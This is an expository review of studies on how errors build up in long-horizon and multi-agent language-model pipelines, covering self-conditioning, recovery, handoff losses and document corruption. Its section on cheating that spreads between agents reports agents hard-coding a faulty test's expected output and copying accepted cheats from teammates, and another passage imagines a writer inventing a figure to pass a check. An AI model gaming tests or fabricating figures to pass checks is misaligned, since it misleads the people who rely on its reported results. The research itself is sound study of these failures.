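Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested language models for self-conditioning with a deliberately simple task. Each model received a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the experimenters named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Because the dictionary and the sequence of words gave the model all the knowledge and planning it needed, any failure was one of execution.

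All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. However, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only add two of them, they were almost perfect over long runs. The errors came from having to keep track of the total while doing both.

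Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed its total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so carrying an old mistake forward can't explain the decline. The growing context could still have caused it. To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

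With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting value, which is the effect of length. The more wrong answers were planted in the history, the further accuracy fell. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards models for succeeding at the task rather than for producing a likely continuation. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect of earlier errors.

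Two other remedies had mixed results:

- **A sliding window.** Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and the smaller the window, the better it did. This works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs. An analyst that has to compare this year's debt with a note from 40 steps earlier couldn't work that way.
- **Self-verification.** Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before each new turn. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checking filled its context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

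The experiment is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These are estimates from reading the annotations, and an agent may keep repeating a bad search because it can't generate a better one, not because its earlier errors influenced it.

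### Does the effect persist in newer models?

The 2026 studies closest to this question used other tasks, and mostly small or older models. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied the correctness and length of a model's own earlier text separately and found that both affected the accuracy of what came next. The correctness of the whole text so far mattered about twice as much as the correctness of the last ten statements. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used puzzles that require exact tracking of a changing state, and likewise found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

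In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, number each record in a ledger. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in its history to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. In 20 further runs, a reminder of the true count before each message brought the model back to the correct numbering within one or two steps. Under Sinha's scoring, every step after the planted error in the uncorrected runs would count as correct, since each number was one more than the last. An error can therefore persist without making the model less accurate at the next step.

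Adding text to the context can also cause errors. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in every run.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that some kinds of error in a model's context can lower its accuracy even when it thinks before answering. They gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. On a set of hard competition problems from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% correct to 19%, GPT-5 from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. On some other sets, the two strongest models did no worse. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so the small losses are uncertain. Models generally did worse even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, and in an arithmetic puzzle their new solutions resembled the wrong draft in structure.

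The two findings about thinking are compatible. Sinha's planted errors were bare totals that a thinking model could ignore, whereas a draft contains a whole line of argument for the same problem. In an agent pipeline, the previous stage's notes are usually more like the draft.

Models can still complete long chains of steps without error. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the ones before. It was reliable because the system sampled the basic operations several times and compared the answers. *LEAD* (2026) found that isolating steps was the main source of stability in long puzzles, but its method keeps some nearby context because the model needs it to correct mistakes.

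### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a deviation from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the faulty test's expected output.

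Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% cheated. Vaid had told the teams that a program would count as accepted if it passed the tests agents could see. When Vaid removed that sentence from the instructions in a follow-up experiment, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

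Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Experiments with planted records confirmed that the cheat itself made a difference. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

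Vaid tested how far cheating spreads from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents and planting one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the agents had learned from each other a trick for one task rather than a general habit of cheating.

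These agents had more reason to copy than a model that repeats an arithmetic slip, because every honest program failed the test and the cheat was an example of code that passed. The results therefore apply best to deviations that help an agent pass a check. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

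The financial pipeline would run a similar risk if its writers could consult earlier reports. If the firm's check requires a figure for every heading, one writer might pass it by inventing a missing number. Other writers who see that report may do the same, so a single bad report could lead to a common-cause failure.

### A model with recovery

The simplest Markov chain that allows for recovery has two states. A run is clean if it contains no error that still affects the result, and contaminated if it does. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability e, and a contaminated run becomes clean with probability r. If cₜ is the share of runs that are clean after t steps, then

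cₜ₊₁ = (1 − e) × cₜ + r × (1 − cₜ)

If every run starts clean, the solution is

cₜ = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ᵗ

Suppose each step has probability e of introducing an error into a clean run. Without recovery, the share of runs still clean after t steps is (1 − e)ᵗ, the product rule. If a run with an error has probability r of recovering at each step, the share of clean runs settles toward r/(e + r) as the task gets longer.

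| Error rate e | Recovery rate r | Clean after 50 steps | Clean after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 36% | 2% |
| 1% | 0 | 61% | 13% |
| 2% | 1% | 48% | 33% |
| 2% | 5% | 72% | 71% |
| 2% | 18% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | 95% |

Without recovery, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% raises the share of clean runs after 50 steps from 36% to 61%. Keeping the error rate at 2% but adding a 5% chance of recovery per step raises the share to 72%, and the advantage over halving the error rate grows as runs get longer. When agents can recover, the long-run share of clean runs depends only on the ratio of the error rate to the recovery rate, so doubling the recovery rate has the same effect on it as halving the error rate.

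"Clean" here includes repaired runs. With e at 2%, 64% of runs contain at least one error by step 50 regardless of the recovery rate, and at a recovery rate of 18%, the agent has repaired the error in most of those runs. The model also keeps r constant, which is probably too optimistic. Under self-conditioning, errors already in the run lead the agent to make more, and it has to repair those as well.

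### How often agents recover

Serval's planted count shows how much the recovery rate, r, can vary. Without reminders r was zero, and with them at least half of the runs recovered after a single step.

Measurements from ordinary runs are harder to convert into r. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B agents eventually repaired 18.7% of their erroneous steps, whereas the 18% in the table is the chance of repair at each step. At 18% per step, agents would repair 99% of errors within 25 steps. If 20 steps remained after a typical error, an eventual repair rate of 18.7% would correspond to an r of only about 1%. Agents corrected every error in just 14.2% of the runs that had any.

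Stronger models also struggle with errors they have already missed once. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs in which agents operated desktop applications. The typical error became evident 17 steps after the agent made it. Hu and colleagues then restarted agents at various points after their own errors without telling them anything was wrong. Even with three attempts, GPT 5.5 completed at most 25.5% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 at most 7.7%. Recognising the error helped little. Averaged over six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected files unchanged or repaired only some of them.

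All these cases came from failed runs, so they exclude the errors that agents caught in time. Agents recover much more often from errors that produce an error message than from those that don't, such as a wrong year in a table. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) counted planning tasks in which an agent's code had failed or the system had rejected a command. Claude Opus 5.5 still completed 48 of 105 such tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon completed 16 of 28.

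Fixing the visible error may not be enough either. In the financial-model tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of the tasks where it had made any, but finished only 9% of them correctly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 50% and 45%. The two models would look almost equally good at recovery if judged only by how often they fixed an error.

Training can raise the recovery rate. Hu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 8,577 runs that began with a real error and ended in a verified repair. After training, the model recognised 35% of its inherited errors, up from 20%. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 9% to 24.5%, compared with 14% after similar training on runs without errors.

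Agents often have the information they need to catch an earlier error but don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction.

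### Errors that nobody can take back

An agent can recover from an error only if it can still undo the damage. It can correct a wrong figure in a draft, but it can't unsend an email, and it can't restore a deleted file unless somebody kept a copy. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would have left the renamed account in place. A reset can also add to the damage, because the restored agent may repeat an action it has already carried out, such as a payment.

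The product rule still applies to permanent errors. Suppose that the total error rate is 2% per step, that a tenth of these errors are permanent, and that agents recover from the rest at 18% per step. The share of clean runs is then about 82% after 50 steps and 61% after 200. If all errors were recoverable, it would be about 90% at both points. Better recovery can't undo permanent errors, so the only way to lose fewer runs to them is to make them rarer, for example by giving agents fewer chances to send messages, delete data or make payments.

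Whether an error is permanent can also depend on when someone finds it. Until the reviewer releases a financial report, correcting a wrong debt figure takes a few model calls. After that, the firm can send out a correction, but a client may already have sold the shares.

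## What is lost when one stage hands work to the next

A pipeline can lose accuracy even when no stage makes a mistake. Suppose the researcher agent has instructions to pass on each company's revenue, costs and debt. One filing shows that revenue fell from 1 billion to 800 million after the company sold a large division in March. The researcher passes on the figures but not the sale, the analyst computes a fall of 20%, and the writer reports that sales are shrinking, although sales in the remaining business grew. Every stage followed its instructions and would pass its component evaluation. No later stage can find the problem by checking the earlier work, because the figures and the calculation are correct.

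### The decomposition tax

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in pipelines that solve maths problems. Each pipeline ran in two versions, with the same model, stages and prompts. In the strict version, only the first stage sees the problem, and each later stage sees only what the previous one wrote. In the full version, the later stages also see the original problem (re-grounding). The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

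The tests covered 21 open-weight models on 200 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. On MATH-500, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems in the strict version of a four-stage pipeline, 55.5% in the full version, and 79.5% in a single call without a pipeline. The 40.5-point gap between the strict and full versions was the largest in the main tests, but 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard did worse in the strict version. Where a single call was clearly better than the strict pipeline, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the difference between those two.

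The first stage of that pipeline had to list the numerical quantities and the question. Such a list can leave out how the quantities are related. If a problem says that Ann has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben, the list might contain only 12, 3 and a question about Ben's apples, and the next stage couldn't tell whether to multiply or divide.

To test this, Bu and colleagues varied one stage's instructions in a three-stage pipeline. They asked the stage to pass on either just the quantities and the question, or those plus "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether they asked for a list or prose. The table shows the tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

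| What the stage passes on | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Asking for the relationships along with a list lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. But the size of the effect depends partly on the rest of the prompt's wording. When the prompts avoided mathematical vocabulary, the tax on the bare list was 11.5 to 35 points lower for the seven models that had one.

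Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, which might help by itself. Bu and colleagues checked this on GSM-Hard with a placebo, in which blanks replaced every word of the problem, or every word but one. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem, but the three models' accuracy was 0.5 to 1 point lower than with no addition. Showing half of the words barely helped either, perhaps because a maths problem with half its words missing is usually unsolvable. The study doesn't show whether the strict pipeline could have done as well by using the extra tokens for a second attempt.

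The tax may be much smaller outside mathematics. It was smaller in all four comparisons on the one non-mathematical task that gave usable results, but those comparisons covered only two models. On MATH-500, newer models still lost accuracy to the tax. Gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of the problems in a single call but lost 37 points to the tax in the four-stage pipeline.

### Which stage should see the problem again

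An engineer who can re-ground only one stage might choose an early one, since later stages depend on its output. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline whose first handoff restated the problem in full and whose second condensed it into a list. They re-grounded either the stage that wrote the list or the stage that read it.

Re-grounding the reader worked better than re-grounding the writer on all seven models and both benchmarks. On MATH-500 with gemma-3-12B, it recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that re-grounding every stage would recover. Re-grounding the writer made accuracy 2.5 points worse than no re-grounding, and on MATH-500 it lowered accuracy on every model. The writer already had a good restatement of the problem and still had to reduce it to a list, so nothing extra reached the next stage.

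Predicting which stage needs help is harder. Bu and colleagues proposed that a stage does worse with a condensed message if it can only write an expression, but not if it can reason step by step. They registered predictions for two new pipelines before running them. Of the four predictions that could distinguish this rule from a simpler one, three failed and the fourth was void. In one pipeline, re-grounding raised gemma-3-12B's score by 9 points at a stage that could only write expressions and by 46 points at a stage that could reason. The firm would therefore have to re-ground its stages one at a time and measure the effect.

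### Recovering from a planted error

In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, the same research team (Bu and Peng, 2026) studied re-grounding after an earlier stage has made a mistake. They planted a bogus calculation step and a wrong answer in the first stage of a four-stage pipeline. Re-derivability is how much of what a stage needs it can rebuild from the original problem, and they varied it by showing the problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages. They tested four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 120 GSM-Hard problems.

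With Qwen3-14B, accuracy after the planted error was 21% when no later stage was given the problem, 53% when one was, and 60% when two or three were. In the one-stage case, the stage given the problem was the one that read the faulty message, and including the problem added only about 60 tokens to a run of about 920. Giving all three stages the problem raised accuracy by 23 to 39 points across the four models. The Llama-3.1-8B results are of little use for judging recovery because the model solved only 20% of the problems even without the error, and the error did not measurably lower its accuracy.

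As a control, Bu and Peng blanked out words in the copies of the problem given to later stages. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 19% with every word blanked and 60% with every word visible, although the prompts were about equally long. Accuracy rose with the share of visible words for all four models. Bu and Peng chose their statistical tests after seeing the accuracy curves for re-grounding, but the differences are far larger than the variation between repeated runs.

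Some of the improvement came from restoring information that the pipeline would have lost even without a planted error. Re-grounding raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 57% to 87% when no error was planted, a gain of 30 points. The gain with a planted error was 39 points, and the difference could be due to chance. In a three-stage pipeline, however, re-grounding left accuracy at 85% when there was no error and raised it by 43 points when there was one.

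Passing on the full message history is a common alternative that can restore something a middle stage left out. But if the first message is wrong, every later stage receives the error along with any results based on it. Bu and Peng tested a history that contained all earlier outputs but not the original problem. Adding this history to a fully re-grounded pipeline with a planted error made no measurable difference on three models and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 7.5 points. Re-grounding still raised accuracy on all four models when they already had the history. Some widely used frameworks, such as AutoGen, include the task in the history, so their agents are less cut off from it than agents in the strict pipelines.

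An agent that reviews the others' work also needs to see the original problem. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that an inspector with access to the chat history could recover up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. Bu and Peng compared inspectors that could and couldn't see the problem, and found that seeing it made a difference of 36 to 61 points. An inspector that couldn't see it corrected none of the Qwen models' answers. In pipelines without an error, such an inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama-3.1-8B. The firm's reviewer would need the filing for the same reason, because a wrong debt figure may look consistent in the notes and the draft.

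### Summaries of summaries

Every stage in these two studies was a single call to a fairly small model without tools. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, on longer work. The agents played 56 text games with hidden rules. In one game with dials, buttons and lamps, the player must discover that two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. Each game's designer wrote a note of at most 300 characters explaining the rules, and agents that received this note nearly always did well.

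Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. In the last four rounds, GPT-6 Astra reached the goal 82% of the time as a single agent and 65% in a chain. All six models did worse in a chain. After eight rounds, the chains had got about as far as a single agent gets in two and a half to four rounds.

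Two more versions showed where the loss came from. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores out of 5 on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| What the player has from earlier rounds | Average score in rounds 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round | 4.24 |

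A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every round, so changing agents caused no loss. Compressing the record into 300 characters reduced performance by about 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note reduced it by a further 1.8 points, or 70% of the total loss.

Liu attributes the loss to how agents discover rules. An agent may see something odd in round two that makes sense only alongside something from round five. If the agent doesn't yet know the observation matters, it leaves that observation out of the note, and no later agent can make the connection. There was practically no loss in games that a model could work out within two rounds.

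When Liu instructed agents to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, their scores barely changed. Asking for relationships probably worked in the maths pipelines because the agent writing the handoff had access to them. In Liu's setup, the remedy is to keep the full record and write each new summary from it. Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work.

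Agents that build software also leave out details when they hand off work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator (an agent that delegates work) wrote instructions for a coding agent. In 29 of 292 builds, it left out a detail that it had and the coding agent needed. For compliance reviews, the builds with such an omission scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The omissions may not explain the whole difference, since harder tasks probably have more details to omit.

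A handoff can also weaken an instruction without removing it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how summaries can turn a firm stop into a caveat. "Do not publish before legal approval" might become "legal approval is pending", and the next agent might then publish. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the surrounding software can also lose information by shortening a tool's output or dropping older messages before an agent reads them.

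### Missing, incomplete and altered messages

In fault injection, researchers deliberately damage part of a system to see how the rest responds. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems. They took the tasks each system normally solved and measured how many it could still solve under each fault.

Camel, a system in which two agents take turns, solved about 67% of tasks when essential information was missing from a message. MetaGPT, whose agents can look up earlier messages in a shared pool, solved more than 90%. But MetaGPT runs its stages in a fixed order, and unworkable plans reduced its figure to as little as 44%. Table-Critic has a judge that sends bad work back for correction, and its figure stayed above 89% when its plans were unworkable. The three systems worked on different kinds of task, so their layouts may not fully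 explain the differences.

Stronger models were sometimes less robust. Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust everything it received, then planted errors in the work. The system solved 6% of the tasks with GPT-5, which followed the instruction, and 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, compared three agent layouts on the same 100 tasks, which included web, office and software work. They dropped, delayed, altered or shortened messages, or replaced them with old ones, and analysed the 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect. The sequential layout passed the worker's evidence through a verifier to a final decision-maker, and the hierarchical layout had a supervisor who relied on one worker. About 3% of these runs succeeded in each of those two layouts. The flat layout also sent the evidence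 straight from the worker to the decision-maker, and 53% of its runs succeeded.

The extra route helped only if the fault occurred after the worker had gathered the evidence. If the message carrying that evidence went missing, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 points higher than the others'. If a message went missing earlier, the advantage was below one point because both routes depended on the missing information. Switching models rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat layout rescued 19% to 27%.

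The 3% success rate partly reflects the scoring, which could count a correct answer as a failure if the evidence for it hadn't arrived. The rate also applies only to runs with a planted fault, so it doesn't measure how often messages go wrong in ordinary use.

Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice, and 76% of the failures they caused showed no immediate sign of trouble. When the evidence message was lost altogether, every failure showed a sign because the next agent was left waiting.

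A layout's name is a poor guide to its resilience. Huang and colleagues found that a hierarchical layout was the most resilient of three, with a performance drop of 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two. In that layout, two subordinate agents exchanged messages with each other, whereas the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' study had only one source of evidence.

### When splitting the work is still worthwhile

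If a problem fits comfortably into one call, a pipeline may only make the result worse. Bu and Peng measured accuracy on their 120 problems without a planted error:

| Model | Single call | Four stages, strict | Four stages, all re-grounded | Three stages, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 80.8% |
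| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 38.3% | 46.7% |

None of the pipelines was reliably better than a single call. The three-stage pipeline was about as good as a single call, so how a task is divided matters as well as whether it is divided.

Another team's results are more favourable to pipelines. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, every stage saw the question, and three structured calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within about one point of a single call on all three datasets. On a programming dataset, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 54% in a single call to 98% in a structured pipeline. However, the answers were single letters, so there was little information to lose in the handoffs.

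A pipeline has a clearer advantage when the work is too long for one agent to handle well. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this as a trade-off. A single agent's error rate rises as its context fills up. A series of agents with fresh contexts avoids that cost but loses something at each handoff. By the product rule, one agent succeeds with probability

P(success) = e^(−G)

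where G is the sum of −ln(1 − εₜ) over the steps and εₜ is the chance of an error at step t. A handoff adds a fixed amount h to the sum. Splitting the task is worthwhile once the fresh contexts have reduced the sum by more than the handoffs have added.

In their illustrative example, an agent checks the transactions in a ledger. Its error rate is about 1% at the start, 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the hundredth. Each handoff costs 0.02, equivalent to a 2% chance of failure. Applying their formula to agents that handle five transactions each gives these success rates:

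| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen also measured the two losses for one model on a real ledger task. They predicted that splitting the task would start to help at about ten steps. It helped at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the split system's success rate was within 9 points of the prediction each time. They didn't test shorter tasks, so the point where splitting starts to help is unconfirmed.

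The model also helps explain why theorists disagree about multi-agent systems. Some prove that a single agent with the same information and computing budget can't do worse than a team that passes summaries, but they assume the agent uses a long context perfectly. In a test that Anchan and Sen cite, an expert-designed division of a long-context task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

Parallel work is another good reason to split a task. The firm can give its 400 companies to separate agents without handoffs, because one company's report doesn't depend on another's. It would face the handoff problem again if it asked an agent to compare the whole industry using only the finished reports.

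Access rights can also require separate agents. The firm might let the researcher read confidential files but not send email, and let another agent send email but not read the files. Giving the second agent access to the files would defeat the purpose of the split, so the researcher would need explicit instructions about what else to pass on, such as the sale of a division that explains a fall in revenue.

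## Small deviations that build up in a shared document or goal

Agents often take turns editing one document, such as a forecast or a contract, and each starts from the previous agent's version. Suppose 16 successive edits each alter a revenue forecast by 0.1%. If every edit raises it, the forecast ends up 1.6% too high. If the changes are random and independent, the root-sum-square gives a typical error of 0.4%. A tolerance stack can handle both of these cases, but not one where 15 edits leave the forecast unchanged and one misplaces the decimal point.

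### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage models do to documents over a long series of edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, with documents such as accounting ledgers, subtitles and recipes. Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version for comparison, which would be expensive to prepare for so many fields. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that a model can reverse. In one task, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order, which would match the original if the model made no mistakes.

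A program compares the two versions and gives a score out of 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Each of 19 models made ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, on documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. The prompt also included distractor files, which covered related subjects but were irrelevant to the task.

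| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, compared with 50% across all 19. Most models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. A short test would have missed some of the differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten.

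Longer documents degraded more. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered its score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. In the main test, removing the distractor files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

Tools for running code and for reading and writing files lowered GPT-5.4's final score to 68.3, and four GPT models lost six points on average. The tasks required the models to understand the text, so a short program could rarely do the work, and the models often rewrote whole files. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says commercial systems can add checks that this simple setup lacked.

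A round trip can't show which of its two edits caused the damage. It may also understate the losses when a model does only part of an edit, because there is less to reverse. An AI judge found that models had only partly carried out about one edit in six, so the true losses may be somewhat larger.

### Large errors in a few edits

The average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents lose most of their points in large drops. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical error if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. These errors caused more than 80% of the total loss for every model. GPT-5.4 lost about 26 points per run to critical errors and only 6 to smaller ones. Since 45% of its runs had no critical errors, the other runs must have lost an average of 48 points to them.

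GPT-5.4 lost an average of 5.7 points in the first round trip and 28.5 after ten. That total lies between the two tolerance-stack estimates, which are 57 points if loss grows in proportion to the number of round trips and 18 if it grows with the square root. Cancelling errors don't explain why the loss slowed, because GPT-5.4's drops add up to 32.7 points per run and later edits restored only about 4 of them.

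Repetition probably explains part of the slowdown. Each document had only five to ten different edits, so most runs reused some edits. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single edit for all ten round trips, it finished at 87.1, compared with 66.9 when it rotated through different edits on the same documents. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different edits would have caused more damage than their main test shows.

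A root-sum-square describes rare, large losses poorly. Suppose each round trip has a 5% chance of removing 50 of a document's 100 points and otherwise removes none. After ten round trips, the average loss is 25 points and the standard deviation is about 34. Both numbers are correct, because the variances of independent losses add up. However, about 60% of documents are intact and the rest have lost 50 points or more, so no document is near the average. The usual limit of three standard deviations above the average would allow a loss of 128 points, which is more than a document has.

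A firm could count critical errors, like the mix-up of thousands and millions, as failures, but it would still have to find them. Document length is a poor way to detect them. Missing content accounted for about 70% of the damage among the weakest models and about a quarter among the strongest, where the rest was content that was present but wrong.

### Newer models and simpler jobs

Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models. They may well do better, since the final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, a model 16 months newer. *WordEval* (2026), which tests edits to Word documents, gives some indication of how newer models fail. Claude Opus 5 returned 59 valid documents that contained errors. Only five of these had a change in the wrong place or an unrequested change. In most of the others, the requested change had the wrong setting or structure.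 These results don't show how errors build up over many edits.

*DocOps* (2026) found that agents often lost track of the document as a whole while making edits that looked reasonable on their own. For example, they left pages out of order or damaged formulas while changing something nearby.

The software that applies an edit can also turn a small deviation into a large one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared ways of specifying where an edit belongs, using 640 edits to Python files. When the edits gave line numbers and the file had shifted by one line, the software silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. When the edits quoted the text to replace, the software either found the exact text or reported a failure. Requiring an exact match therefore makes hidden errors visible, and agents are much more likely to repair visible errors.

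Agents preserve content much better when they only have to pass it on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model restated material through six handoffs. It lost 0.4 percentage points of the content in free prose, and structured formats showed no steady decline. The paper attributes the much larger losses in other pipelines to weak models or to stages that have to transform the content. The financial pipeline's writer has to transform the notes into prose, but the table of figures could pass through every stage unchanged.

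### Adding up distortion over many tool calls

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, offer a mathematical bound on how errors accumulate when an agent repeatedly looks something up and answers. They give each answer a distortion score between 0 and 1:

Δ = (1 − λ) × d_facts + λ × d_meaning

Here d_facts is the weighted share of facts that appear in the answer or in the reference but not in both. The term d_meaning compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. The weight λ sets how much each term counts. The total distortion D(T) is the sum of the scores over T steps.

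Fan and colleagues assume that a change in one answer affects the next by at most α, and that its influence then shrinks by a factor β at each further step. For a simple chain, they prove that with probability at least 1 − η

D(T) ≤ expected D(T) + (1 + C) × √(2T × ln(1/η)), where C = α/(1 − β)

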